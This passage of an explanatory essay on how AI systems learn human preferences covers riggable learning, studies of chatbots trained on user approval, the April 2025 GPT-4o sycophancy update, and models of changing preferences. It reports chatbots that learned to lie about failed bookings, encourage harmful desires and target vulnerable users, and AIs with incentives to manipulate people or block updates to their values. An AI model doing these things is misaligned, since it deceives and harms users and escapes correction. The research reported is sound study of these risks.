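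But nobody would have chosen a reward function like 1.5*B* − 0.5*D*, and the equivalence doesn't remove bad behaviour. The chess AI's process also has an uninfluenceable counterpart, and since the best policy is the same under both, an AI using the counterpart would also make the swap and play to lose. So the correct reward function has to depend on facts that are both outside the AI's control and the right ones, such as what the residents want.

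### What people would have said without the AI

Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They imagine telling an AI to maximise a reward function that someone writes down and puts in an envelope. If the person wrote it an hour ago, the AI can't influence it. If the person will write it in an hour's time, the AI can put its own message in the envelope instead. A third option is to tell the AI to maximise whatever the person would have written in an hour's time if nobody had switched the AI on. It could still tamper with the real envelope but would gain nothing, because its own message is no evidence of what the person would have written.

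To apply this generally, the designers choose a default policy *π*, such as doing nothing, which the AI doesn't have to follow. In each possible world, the correct reward function is the one that the original process would have learned if the AI had followed *π*:

P(*R* | *η*_*π*, *μ*) = Σ_*h* P(*h* | *π*, *μ*) × P(*R* | *h*, *ρ*).

The researchers tested this remedy in a simulated version of the career example, on a grid of twelve squares. The money that a banker wants is one step north of the AI's starting point, and a doctor's stethoscope is one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Reaching the money adds 10 to the AI's score if banking is correct, reaching the stethoscope adds 1 if medicine is correct, and each step subtracts 0.1. The standard AI adopts the answer of the first parent it visits and stays at 50–50 between the two careers if it visits neither.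 The counterfactual AI's default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so for that AI the correct career is whatever she would say. The researchers also used her answer to score both AIs.

| What the parents would say | Standard AI | Counterfactual AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor (known in advance) | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
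| Both doctor (known in advance) | Takes the money without asking: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once: 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father and obeys him: 2.45 on average | Asks the mother and obeys her: 5.0 on average |
| Both the same, either equally likely | Asks the father: 5.2 on average | Asks the father: 5.2 on average |

When both parents would say doctor, the standard AI has enough information to work out that medicine is correct. But until it asks, its rule gives banking a 50% chance of being correct, so it values the money at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. It behaves like the AI that avoids hearing "cake". When the mother would say banker, it walks over to ask her even though it already knows her answer, because its goal will change only when she says it.

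When the parents answer independently, the two AIs' scores depend on the researchers' choice of the mother as the authority. The standard AI would do better if the father were the authority. The case where both parents would say doctor is stronger evidence for the remedy, because the standard AI does badly there whichever parent is the authority.

### What the remedy costs

To use the remedy, designers have to define the uninfluenced answer before launch. For the water AI, they might specify the goal that residents would have chosen in a vote next June if the AI had never started. They would have to say who may vote, what question is on the ballot, and what counts as the AI never having started. Armstrong and colleagues accept that even the instruction to ask a parent requires definitions of "asking" and "parent". They write that uninfluenceable learning requires much to be "sorted out rigorously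 in advance", and that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. They hope that an almost unriggable process might be easier to specify and change.

As in Christiano's design, the designers fix only the definition, and the AI can keep observing people for evidence of how they would have voted. An assistance game also relies on a fixed definition, since nothing the AI does can change the human's goal *θ*. In a real town, the AI's actions might change what residents want, so designers using an assistance game must decide which version of the residents *θ* refers to.

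The answer people would give without the AI's influence may also be a poor guide to their reflective preferences. If only the water AI can discover the lead in the old pipes, residents without the AI would have voted to keep the pipes, and an AI that follows that vote would keep them too. The designers could instead have the AI follow the vote residents would cast after hearing the relevant facts, but they would then need to say which facts are relevant and who presents them fairly. Settling those questions is much of the work of defining reflective preferences.

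The hypothetical town also becomes harder to predict over time. After a month, the real residents' views are very good evidence of what they would have said without the AI. After thirty years, many residents will have grown up with the AI, and it will have to guess what they would have thought if they hadn't. A default policy that refers to one early vote would avoid this problem, but it would miss later changes in people's preferences that have nothing to do with the AI.

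### Training chatbots on their users' approval

The AIs in these examples plan ahead and know how their learning rules work. Commercial chatbots learn differently. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so if users provide the scores, it favours whatever reliably wins their approval, even if the chatbot has no plan to influence anyone.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developers had already trained to avoid harmful answers. Other language models simulated the users and rated the answers. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the answers rated highly and away from those rated poorly.

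In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded or to raise doubts about the trip. In a setting that resembled therapy, users approved when the chatbot supported a harmful desire, such as a wish to take drugs, and it learned to encourage such desires. In a third setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The simulation gave those who tried it a good experience, which could raise their later ratings, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Most of this behaviour was absent before training and appeared within a few rounds.

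The third setting is the closest to motivated value selection, because the chatbot's advice changes what users do and then how they judge it. The researchers acknowledged that this setting was unrealistic. In the booking setting, the user still wants the ticket, and approves only because he believes he has one.

Williams and colleagues then changed the mix of therapy users so that only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise this minority from their background descriptions, even when the descriptions didn't say they were gullible, and behaved properly with the others. A developer who looked only at average behaviour could easily miss the problem, and scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often didn't change.

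Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. In the therapy setting, adding examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce it, even when they made up 75% of the training data. They did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about success and learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

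The researchers looked for signs of intent by letting one trained chatbot write down its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often included plans to manipulate or deceive him for his own benefit. Williams and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about whether the manipulation was deliberate, because earlier research had found that a language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer. They also had no real users, and when they tried to train the chatbot over conversations of up to ten steps, the training was too unstable to increase the harm. The experiments show that training on approval can produce manipulative behaviour when some users reward it, but how many real users would do so was still unknown.

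### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months later, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic: the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

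The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

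OpenAI's checks before the release failed partly because some of them relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. When the company gave the update to a small number of users, they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. Within two days of the full release, usage data and internal signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear.

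The episode is good evidence that real users can approve of a model that its developers soon judge to be bad for them. It is weaker evidence that the ratings caused the change, because OpenAI made several changes at once and published no measurements of their separate effects. Neither account describes any sign that the model planned to win approval or tried to change its users' values, and OpenAI's explanation, a badly balanced set of rewards, doesn't require a plan.

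### What real users reward

A study at Meta isolated the effect of user feedback more clearly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would mark an answer with a heart, which users did for about one answer in a thousand. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, varying only the weight given to this prediction, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

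| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate (0.1) | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| High (0.3) | +28% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly and for no reason. Its helpfulness score fell by 4% with the moderate weight and 16% with the high weight. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. An AI that learns what people want by asking them would need to ask more.

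*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots already in public use, describes a similar bias. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to an early clarifying question, so models trained to predict thumbs-up favoured long answers over questions. The models also favoured flattery, because users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common. The developers did not train directly on these predictions and used them only as additional scores for ranking candidate answers.

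In both cases, the chatbots or the reward models picked up surface features that tend to go with approval. Saying "bye" too often is much milder than identifying vulnerable people and encouraging their worst habits. Neither study reports anything like that, but neither was designed to find it. Average rates across a million prompts could hide behaviour aimed at a small minority, as they did in the simulations.

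Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more serious effects in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They used automated tools to find conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms received more thumbs-up than average. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the riskier answer higher.

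Many of these users asked for complete scripts for messages to partners or relatives and sent them unchanged, so the chatbot didn't have to pressure them. The study measured the potential for harm and the approval that went with it, but didn't examine the chatbot's goals. The researchers noted that some people may simply like to defer to others.

Sharma and colleagues also found a small number of cases in which the harm had actually happened. In about fifty, users sent messages that the chatbot had written or coached, and many soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". An AI that waited a day before asking these people for a rating might have learned something closer to their reflective preferences. In about fifty others, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that the chatbot had endorsed, and some had ended relationships or lost money because of them. Most still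 believed the theories, so they would probably have given another thumbs-up if asked later in the conversation.

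## Whose preferences count when people change

A man who has come to believe a chatbot's conspiracy theory may be grateful to the chatbot, even though the prospect of believing it would have appalled him a month earlier. An AI meant to serve him has to follow his earlier standards, his current ones, or some combination of the two.

A fixed model made before the change would protect him here. The main objection to fixed models is that they also preserve old preferences that people have good reason to drop. Suppose engineers had launched the water AI with a fixed model of the town's preferences when hardly anyone there minded factories emptying waste into the river. Two generations later, it would still allow the waste, even if the residents' grandchildren objected.

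Defenders of fixed models can reply that the engineers should have recorded reflective preferences, which already include the changes that people would endorse. If the original residents would have turned against the waste after learning what it did to people downstream, their reflective preferences were against it from the start.

This reply works well when people change because they learn a fact. It also copes with new circumstances, since designers can write into a scoring rule in advance that a household with a baby needs more hot water. It has more trouble with changes that no fact requires. At thirty Ruth may love the sound of the weir below her house, and at seventy she may want silence, without being wrong at either age. On reflection, the young Ruth might want the AI to give the old Ruth whatever she prefers, and designers could write that wish into a fixed definition. But the AI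 would then have to observe the old Ruth to apply it, and it could make its work easier by influencing what she prefers.

### Where reflection could end

The reply also depends on reflection leading to a definite result. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Muehlhauser and Hibbard disagreed about how hard it would be to tell an AI to learn human values. Muehlhauser asked which algorithm would do the extrapolating if "values" meant what people would value after extrapolation. Two reasonable algorithms might give different answers for the same person.

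Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to support a dam and will hear two arguments. One is that a river matters apart from its benefits to people, and the other is that a town should spend money only on what benefits people. Either would persuade her if she heard it first, and she judges each new argument partly by how well it fits what she already accepts. If she hears the argument about the river first, she finds the other too narrow and opposes the dam. If she hears it second, she finds it sentimental and supports the dam. Either way, she later thinks she reasoned well.

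Psychologists have found milder effects of this sort. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that the wording and order of survey questions change people's answers, and that people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. These findings don't show that the effects would survive long reflection. Given enough time, Ruth could hear both arguments in both orders and notice how the order affected her. But if her reflection includes many difficult choices, the early ones may shape the later ones.

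Which version of a person the AI starts from may matter too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Bob, whom an AI could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob as he is now never wants to see conspiracy material, while Bob the believer always wants to see it. Each wants his preference to hold even if his beliefs later change. Reflection might still lead them to agree, because conspiracy theories make factual claims that Bob could check. It is less likely to settle a disagreement between a man who has devoted himself to a monastery and the ambitious man he might have been.

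Designers could respond by defining reflection as many hypothetical runs, with different starting points and orders of argument. If all of a hundred simulated Ruths want the lead pipes gone, but 55 oppose the dam and 45 support it, the AI could replace the pipes and leave the dam to the town. Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would also hold back when the results are too scattered. This is sensible if the decision about the dam can wait. If the decision is urgent, the AI might follow the 55, but that majority may depend on how the designers chose the runs.

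Learning at run time doesn't remove the difficulty. The living Ruth hears the arguments in only one order, so the AI sees only one of the sets of preferences she might have formed. If the AI also controls which argument she hears first, it can choose which preferences she ends up with.

### An agent that learns and an agent that acts

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, accepted in his exchange with Muehlhauser that experience changes people's preferences, noting that "propaganda works". His own design starts from a different problem, which is that an AI needs to be powerful to learn human values accurately, but a powerful AI isn't safe until it knows them. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, he therefore divides the work between two agents.

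The first agent only learns. It watches people, their surroundings and their conversations with many separate, human-level AIs. These surrogates do the talking because the first agent must learn how people respond to an AI without acting itself. After a period that the designers choose, it reports the program *q* that makes this quantity largest:

P(*h* | *q*) × *ρ*(*q*)

Here *h* is the record of everything it has observed, P(*h* | *q*) is the probability that the program would produce that record, and *ρ*(*q*) is a starting weight that favours short programs. Each extra bit of length divides the weight by four, so a program that is two bits longer has to make the record more than sixteen times as probable to be chosen over the shorter one.

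Hibbard proves that this agent will report its best model accurately and take no unintended action. The record is complete before the agent begins its calculation, so its report can't change the record. The agent also doesn't predict the effects of its report. The proof is sound for the agent as he defines it, but the design requires safe, human-level surrogates to exist first.

The second agent acts in the world and uses the model to judge possible futures. It has the modelled residents score each future from 0 to 1, because no living person could evaluate so many. Christiano's simulated person was supposed to have a very long time to think, but Hibbard's modelled residents look around a possible future only briefly before scoring it. Their scores are therefore closer to informed first impressions than to reflective preferences.

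### A utility function with three arguments

If the second agent asked the people living in each future how satisfied they were, it would have a reason to make them easy to satisfy. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, admits that his own proposal of 2001, which would have rewarded an AI for happy faces and voices, had this flaw. His remedy is to separate the people who judge from the future they are judging, with a utility function of the form

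*u*(*h*_m, *h*_x, *h*′).

- *h*_m is the history from which the AI learned its model.
- *h*_x is the history up to the moment whose people do the judging.
- *h*′ is the possible history that they judge.

At first Hibbard sets *h*_x equal to *h*_m, so people as they are when the second agent starts judge every later outcome. To find Ruth's score for the town in thirty years, the AI runs two copies of the model, one containing Ruth as she was on launch day and the other containing the future town. The modeled Ruth explores the town by sight and sound and then scores it. The AI can't raise that score by changing the living Ruth because, as in uninfluenceable learning, it can't control the standard.

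When the designers create the second agent, they list the people whose preferences count. Hibbard leaves out people born later so that the AI gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please. Parents or guardians answer for young children. Everyone's score has the same range, but the AI passes each score through a curve that rises more slowly as scores increase, so improvements count more for people with low scores. If the curve were log₂(1 + *x*), raising someone from 0 to 0.1 would add about 0.14 to the total before averaging, while raising someone from 0.9 to 1 would add about 0.07.

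Hibbard's design therefore begins by favouring the people alive at launch, as they are then, because the AI can't alter a past judgement. He concedes that people in the model would see and hear a future without living in it. He adds that nobody could compute his equations exactly with the resources of this universe, so any real version would be an approximation.

### Letting the judges change

In the earlier paper, Hibbard saw risks both in updating the residents' values and in leaving them unchanged, and he didn't settle the matter. In the book he concludes that the AI must update them periodically. People will become richer and better educated, and he thinks they would consider it a catastrophe if AI kept serving their old values. He asks whether anyone would want the world today to be run according to the prejudices of past centuries.

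He also suggests that the people already on the list decide by consensus which new beings to add. Residents who have died stay on the list with a score of 0, so the AI can't improve the average by getting rid of people who are hard to satisfy.

An AI that updates its model of human preferences has a reason to shape the people it expects will later judge its work. If it instead plans only by present values, it has a reason to block the next update, because afterwards it would pursue something else. Hibbard's solution is to have each action's results judged by people as they were just before the action, and to give no credit to actions that raise scores by changing people.

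The AI applies this test to its past actions. It takes the events that followed an action and compares two scores for them, one from people as they were just before the action and one from people as they were at some later time *n*:

*δ*(*n*) = score from people at time *n* − score from people just before the action.

Suppose the AI runs a campaign that makes residents love a dam. Before the campaign they would have scored the result at 0.3, and afterwards they score it at 0.9, so the difference, *δ*, is 0.6. Hibbard's strictest condition requires that *δ* never be above 0, so the AI records the campaign's value as 0 and learns that such campaigns gain it nothing. His two weaker conditions apply to the average and the trend of the differences, which would allow some temporary rises.

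The test would catch crude manipulation, but also welcome changes. If free lessons give residents a love of swimming, the residents will value the river pool more than before, and the lessons will fail the strictest condition. The test also compares people before and after an action, rather than with and without it, so an action can fail because of changes that would have happened anyway, for example as children grow up.

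### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues model changing preferences with a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has these parts:

- a set of states *s* that the world can be in
- a set Θ of "cognitive states" *θ* that a person can be in, each including anything that affects her judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and moods
- a set of actions *a* for the AI
- a rule giving the probability of each next state and next *θ*, given the present ones and the AI's action
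- a reward function for each *θ*

In this framework the AI may know the person's *θ* perfectly, and its actions can change *θ*, whereas in an assistance game the AI doesn't know *θ* and can't change it. Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by the standards of every *θ* the person could come to have.

Suppose the AI can either leave Ruth alone, in which case the river stays full (A), or spend a year changing her mind and then build a dam (B). Ruth now values A at 5 and B at 3, but after a year of the AI's influence, she would value B at 9. If the AI goes by her current values, it should leave her alone, because she prefers A to B. If it goes by the values she would hold when the outcome arrives, it should influence her and build the dam, because she would then value B at 9, whereas she would value A at only 5 if left alone. The AI can know all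 of these numbers and still not know which plan to choose, because the choice depends on which of her values count.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what the AI should do. In the table below, *R*(*t*; *θ*) is the score that a person in state *θ* gives to what happens at step *t*. The person starts in state *θ*₀ and ends in state *θ*_*H*. All sums are expected values.

| Notion | What the AI tries to achieve | What it does with Ruth |
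|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The largest Σ_*t* *R*(*t*; *θ*_*t*), with each moment judged by the self living through it | Influences her, 9 to 5 |
| Final reward | The largest Σ_*t* *R*(*t*; *θ*_*H*), with everything judged by the last self | Influences her, 9 to 5 |
| Initial reward | The largest Σ_*t* *R*(*t*; *θ*₀), with everything judged by the first self | Leaves her alone, 5 to 3 |
| Natural shifts reward | The largest total as judged by the selves she would have had if the AI had done nothing | Leaves her alone, 5 to 3 |
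| Constrained real-time reward | The largest real-time reward that doesn't alter how she would have changed anyway | Leaves her alone |
| Myopic reward | The largest *R*(*t*; *θ*_*t*) at the present step only | Has no reason to influence her, since that scores nothing at the time |
| Privileged reward | The largest Σ_*t* *R*(*t*; *θ*\*), where *θ*\* is a self that the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers' choice |
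| ParetoUD | An outcome at least as good as inaction for every possible self, which no other such outcome improves on for one self without harming another | Leaves her alone, because her present self would lose 2 |

Under most of these notions, the AI would leave Ruth alone, but Carroll and colleagues found cases in which each of them goes wrong. An AI that maximises real-time reward will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. His original self scores the first push at −100, but once he is a believer he scores each further push at +100. More generally, Carroll and colleagues proved that, in a simple class of problems with two selves, an AI that plans far enough ahead will influence a person if her new self would give it higher scores on average in the long run. If the campaign annoyed Ruth enough to lose 20 points and then raised her daily score from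 5 to 9, the AI would make up the loss in five days.

Final reward is worse for Bob, because it gives the AI an incentive to influence him even if the AI plans only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles final reward, since people judge a chatbot's answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

Initial reward can also lead an AI to change someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this wish pushes him into poetry. He comes to hate the life, but the AI keeps him in it even though he loses 10 points per step by his new standards. Natural shifts reward can lead to the same result for Derek, and an AI using it wouldn't help people improve beyond how they would have changed anyway.

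Myopic AIs don't plan to influence people, but they can still do it. A recommender that looks one step ahead will offer clickbait because it gets more clicks now, even though it makes users trust the recommendations less later. By contrast, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD are often so restrictive that they prevent the AI from doing anything.

Coherent extrapolated volition is a form of privileged reward, in which *θ*\* is the person after ideal reflection. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this if the designers choose a self whose standards lead to good behaviour, but they think such a self is hard to choose in complex settings. They also show that the mathematics may not be enough to identify the right self. If the year of influence consisted of honest lessons about floods, many people would side with the later Ruth, even though the numbers would be the same.

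For each of the eight notions, the researchers found at least one simple example in which an AI following it would influence people badly or be too cautious. This doesn't prove that every possible notion must fail, and one that fails for Bob might work well in a real waterworks. The researchers are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which self should count.

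### Preserving old values and rewarding persuasion

The framework also shows that an AI that learns continually can lock in values, holding people to those of one moment, as firmly as an AI with a fixed model. If the designers measure Bob's preferences when he is already a believer, an AI that serves those preferences will keep showing him conspiracy material. If he drifts back to his old views, it will try to convert him again. Measuring his preferences again every year may not help, since Bob the believer will keep saying that he wants to stay as he is.

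Following people's current preferences has the opposite danger, because it rewards whoever shapes them. If the water AI does what residents want at the moment, a construction company that persuades them to want a dam gets the AI to build it. The more powerful the AI, the more a successful campaign is worth, whether a company, a politician or the AI itself runs it. With a fixed model, campaigning after launch gains nothing, but people have a strong reason to campaign before the designers close the archive. Defining preferences as what people would want on reflection weakens that incentive, provided that residents would then see through the campaign, whatever preferences they started with.

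### When one person wants two things at once

An AI may also follow the wrong part of a person even when her preferences stay the same. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies people whose behaviour doesn't match their interests. In one example, someone wants calm music while she works but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. Her deliberate side decides whether to start listening, and her impulsive side decides how long she listens. She listens longer to the singer, so an app that maximises listening time keeps playing the singer's songs.

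She can teach the app by refusing those songs, but each refusal costs her some enjoyment now. When other users' habits push the app strongly towards the singer, refusing is worthwhile only if the number of future steps she effectively takes into account is greater than

*r*_calm / (*r*_calm − *r*_singer),

where each *r* is the benefit she gets from that music. If calm music is worth 5 and the singer is worth 4, she has to look more than 5/(5 − 4) = 5 steps ahead. If she doesn't, she ends up serving the app's goal.

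Shirali proves that a button for showing disinterest, which takes a little effort to press, can lower this threshold. If she listens to the singer twice as long as to calm music and pressing the button takes an effort of 0.5, she needs to look only 3.5 steps ahead. These results come from a mathematical model in which users know what benefits them and the app knows how they behave, so they don't show how well such a button would work in practice. But they suggest that an AI that learns from behaviour should give people an easy way to say that their behaviour is misleading.

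### Limits on how far an AI may change people

Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences, so designers should govern the influence instead of trying to eliminate it. In their proposal, the AI tries to improve its estimate of a person's well-being within five limits:

- **Inner coherence.** It should not create too much conflict between her immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and values.
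- **Reflective endorsement.** At the end of the period, she should not strongly wish that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence.** It should not move her preferences too far or too fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity.** It should not make her less accurate about facts that affect her preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

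Reflective endorsement would not protect Ruth from the campaign for the dam, because by the time she looks back, she values the dam at 9 and is glad to have it. The limit on influence could protect her. The campaign moves her valuation by 6 points, so a limit of 2 points would rule it out, but a limit of 7 would allow it. Even then, epistemic integrity would rule out a campaign that worked by misleading her about floods.

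Kanwal and Tran offer this as a sketch and haven't tested it on anyone. They leave open how to measure preferences, how large the limits should be and which baseline to use. In education, they suggest, designers might use a human tutor as the baseline. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when someone's preferences come from addiction or discrimination, because that person may need help to change. Designers would still have to decide which changes count as improvements, and a limit strict enough to protect Ruth from the campaign could also prevent an AI from helping an addict to stop wanting a drug.

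## What language models show about stored and updated preferences

Limits like these depend on a good estimate of what a person wants now. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, offer some evidence of how good that estimate can be before an AI has interacted with the person. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, much of it by people writing about what they want, regret and argue about. This training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the weights hold a great deal of information about people before anyone uses the model. If the town put a language model in charge of its water, the model wouldn't need to observe the residents to predict that they don't want lead in it.

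### Knowing what people value and acting on it

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that language models had made part of the problem of specifying human values easier. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had often said it would be hard to write a function that rates how good any outcome is, because human values are so complex. Barnett thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, came close to being such a function, because people could describe an outcome to it, ask whether it was good, and get an answer nearly as sensible as an average person's.

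He argued that designers now had a usable account of human values that they could consult and, in principle, build into a machine. He wasn't claiming that anyone had expected a superintelligent AI to misunderstand people, or that GPT-4 cared about human values.

In the discussion of Barnett's essay, Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. Complexity mattered to him because values that take a lot of information to describe are harder for designers to get into what the AI pursues. One commenter summed up Barnett's answer as a short piece of code that calls GPT and asks it what is good. A critic objected that "dial a random phone number and ask" is just as short, and that nobody thinks it would make a powerful AI safe. Others thought the comparison was unfair because a stranger on the phone is slower than the AI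 and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model could be part of the AI and share its understanding of the situation.

That defends the quality of the advice well, but it doesn't explain why the AI would follow it. The water AI could use an excellent model of the residents to predict which complaints it can safely ignore. A commenter on the other side asked how the critics could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. Vojta Kovarik, who sided with the critics, accepted that current models care about people's preferences, but doubted that a much more powerful AI would keep doing so under much stronger pressure to optimise.

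The dispute is also about timing. In the older view, an AI would come to understand people only while it was running, too late for its designers to use that understanding when they wrote its goals. Language models acquired much of this understanding while they were still too weak to take over. One of Barnett's critics conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected this so early, but he didn't think it solved a major part of the problem.

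A year later, Barnett restated his case in terms of behaviour. He wrote that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them, while the machines in the old thought experiments pursued a flawed goal literally and to an extreme. This is evidence about how models act as well as what they know, but it comes from models far less capable than the AI in those thought experiments.

Barnett's standard was also the judgement of ordinary people. He considered coherent extrapolated volition an ideal to hope for, but thought humanity could survive with less. A Friendly AI, however, is supposed to act on people's reflective preferences, and a model that judged only as well as the average resident might have chosen to keep the lead pipes.

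### How well a model can stand in for one person

An AI that serves Ruth also has to know how she differs from her neighbours. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of this a language model can learn from an interview. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The researchers then gave a language model each transcript and asked it to respond as that person would to questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of attitudes.

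People don't always give the same answer twice, so the participants answered the questions again two weeks later. The researchers originally divided each simulation's accuracy by the person's consistency. If Ruth repeats 80% of her answers and her simulation matches 68% of them, its adjusted score is 68/80 = 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that the study's original result was also 85%, compared with about 70% for simulations that had only demographic facts such as age and sex.

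A later version of the study, which used Claude Opus 5.5, gives unadjusted figures. Participants repeated 79.5% of their answers. Simulations based on interviews matched 69.4% of them, and simulations that also had survey responses matched 72.8%. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question, which requires no knowledge of the individual, would have matched 59.3%, an adjusted score of about 75%. The best simulations covered about two-thirds of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5%.

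The interviews and surveys didn't help predict choices that had money at stake. In five economic games, such as one in which a player decides how much money to share, none of these simulations did better than predicting that everyone would make the average choice, and the simulated players were more rational than the real ones.

Other researchers call simulations of this kind "digital twins". *Twin-2K-500* (2025) released a public dataset of more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 Americans, and reported twins that predicted people's answers 87% as accurately as people repeated their own. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues ran 19 new studies with people from this group and compared their answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy by distance, so a twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answers 5 scores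 1 − 1/6, or 83%. They also measured correlation, which shows whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that do the same.

| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Once the model had the demographic facts, the long record made almost no difference to accuracy and only slightly helped the model tell people apart. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the twins were less accurate for people with lower incomes and less education.

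*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains how a twin can score well without capturing what is distinctive about the person. Suppose residents rate a full river at 6 out of 10 on average, and Ruth rates it at 9. A model that answers 6 for everyone will look fairly accurate across the town but will miss Ruth's higher rating. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues reanalysed, predicting the average answer for everyone beat the language model.

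Participants in one dataset answered the same questions twice, and about 61% of their variation around the average was stable. The rest was noise. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions, as when Ruth cares more than most people about herons and less than most about fountains. The language model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. Further training on human answers made two models worse at predicting this part.

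A simple statistical model did better than the language model when it could also learn from other people's answers to the new question. In the Twin-2K-500 data, it explained 15.4% of the variation around the average, compared with 5.3% for the language model. This favours an AI that keeps learning. When the town faces a new question, a few hundred residents' answers to it may predict Ruth's answer better than a longer file on her would.

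Park and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Their best simulations agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time, so they had captured something specific to that person. Newer models may explain some of the difference from Peng and colleagues' results, but so may the questions. The interviews contained the answer to about one in ten survey questions and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about situations that the twins' records mostly didn't cover.

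Models predict groups much better than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 saw a few examples and then predicted how groups would answer new survey questions. On average, about 3% of the predicted answers would have had to move to another option to match the real results. The town council could therefore learn a lot from such a model about the residents as a group, but much less about Ruth. Turning a language model into a chatbot may also remove some of this knowledge. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a benchmark called Psych-201, on which the training that follows text prediction made several families of models behave less like people.

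All of these tests score a model against what people said or did, so they don't measure how well it predicts reflective preferences. Peng and colleagues found that twins often gave better-informed answers than their human counterparts, and reasonably counted this as a distortion. Some of those answers might be closer to what the people would say on reflection, but the researchers didn't design their studies to test this.

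### Optimising against a frozen reward model

A stored model of preferences can answer questions well and still fail once an AI tries hard to score highly on it, which is an example of Goodhart's law. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in the reward models used in RLHF.

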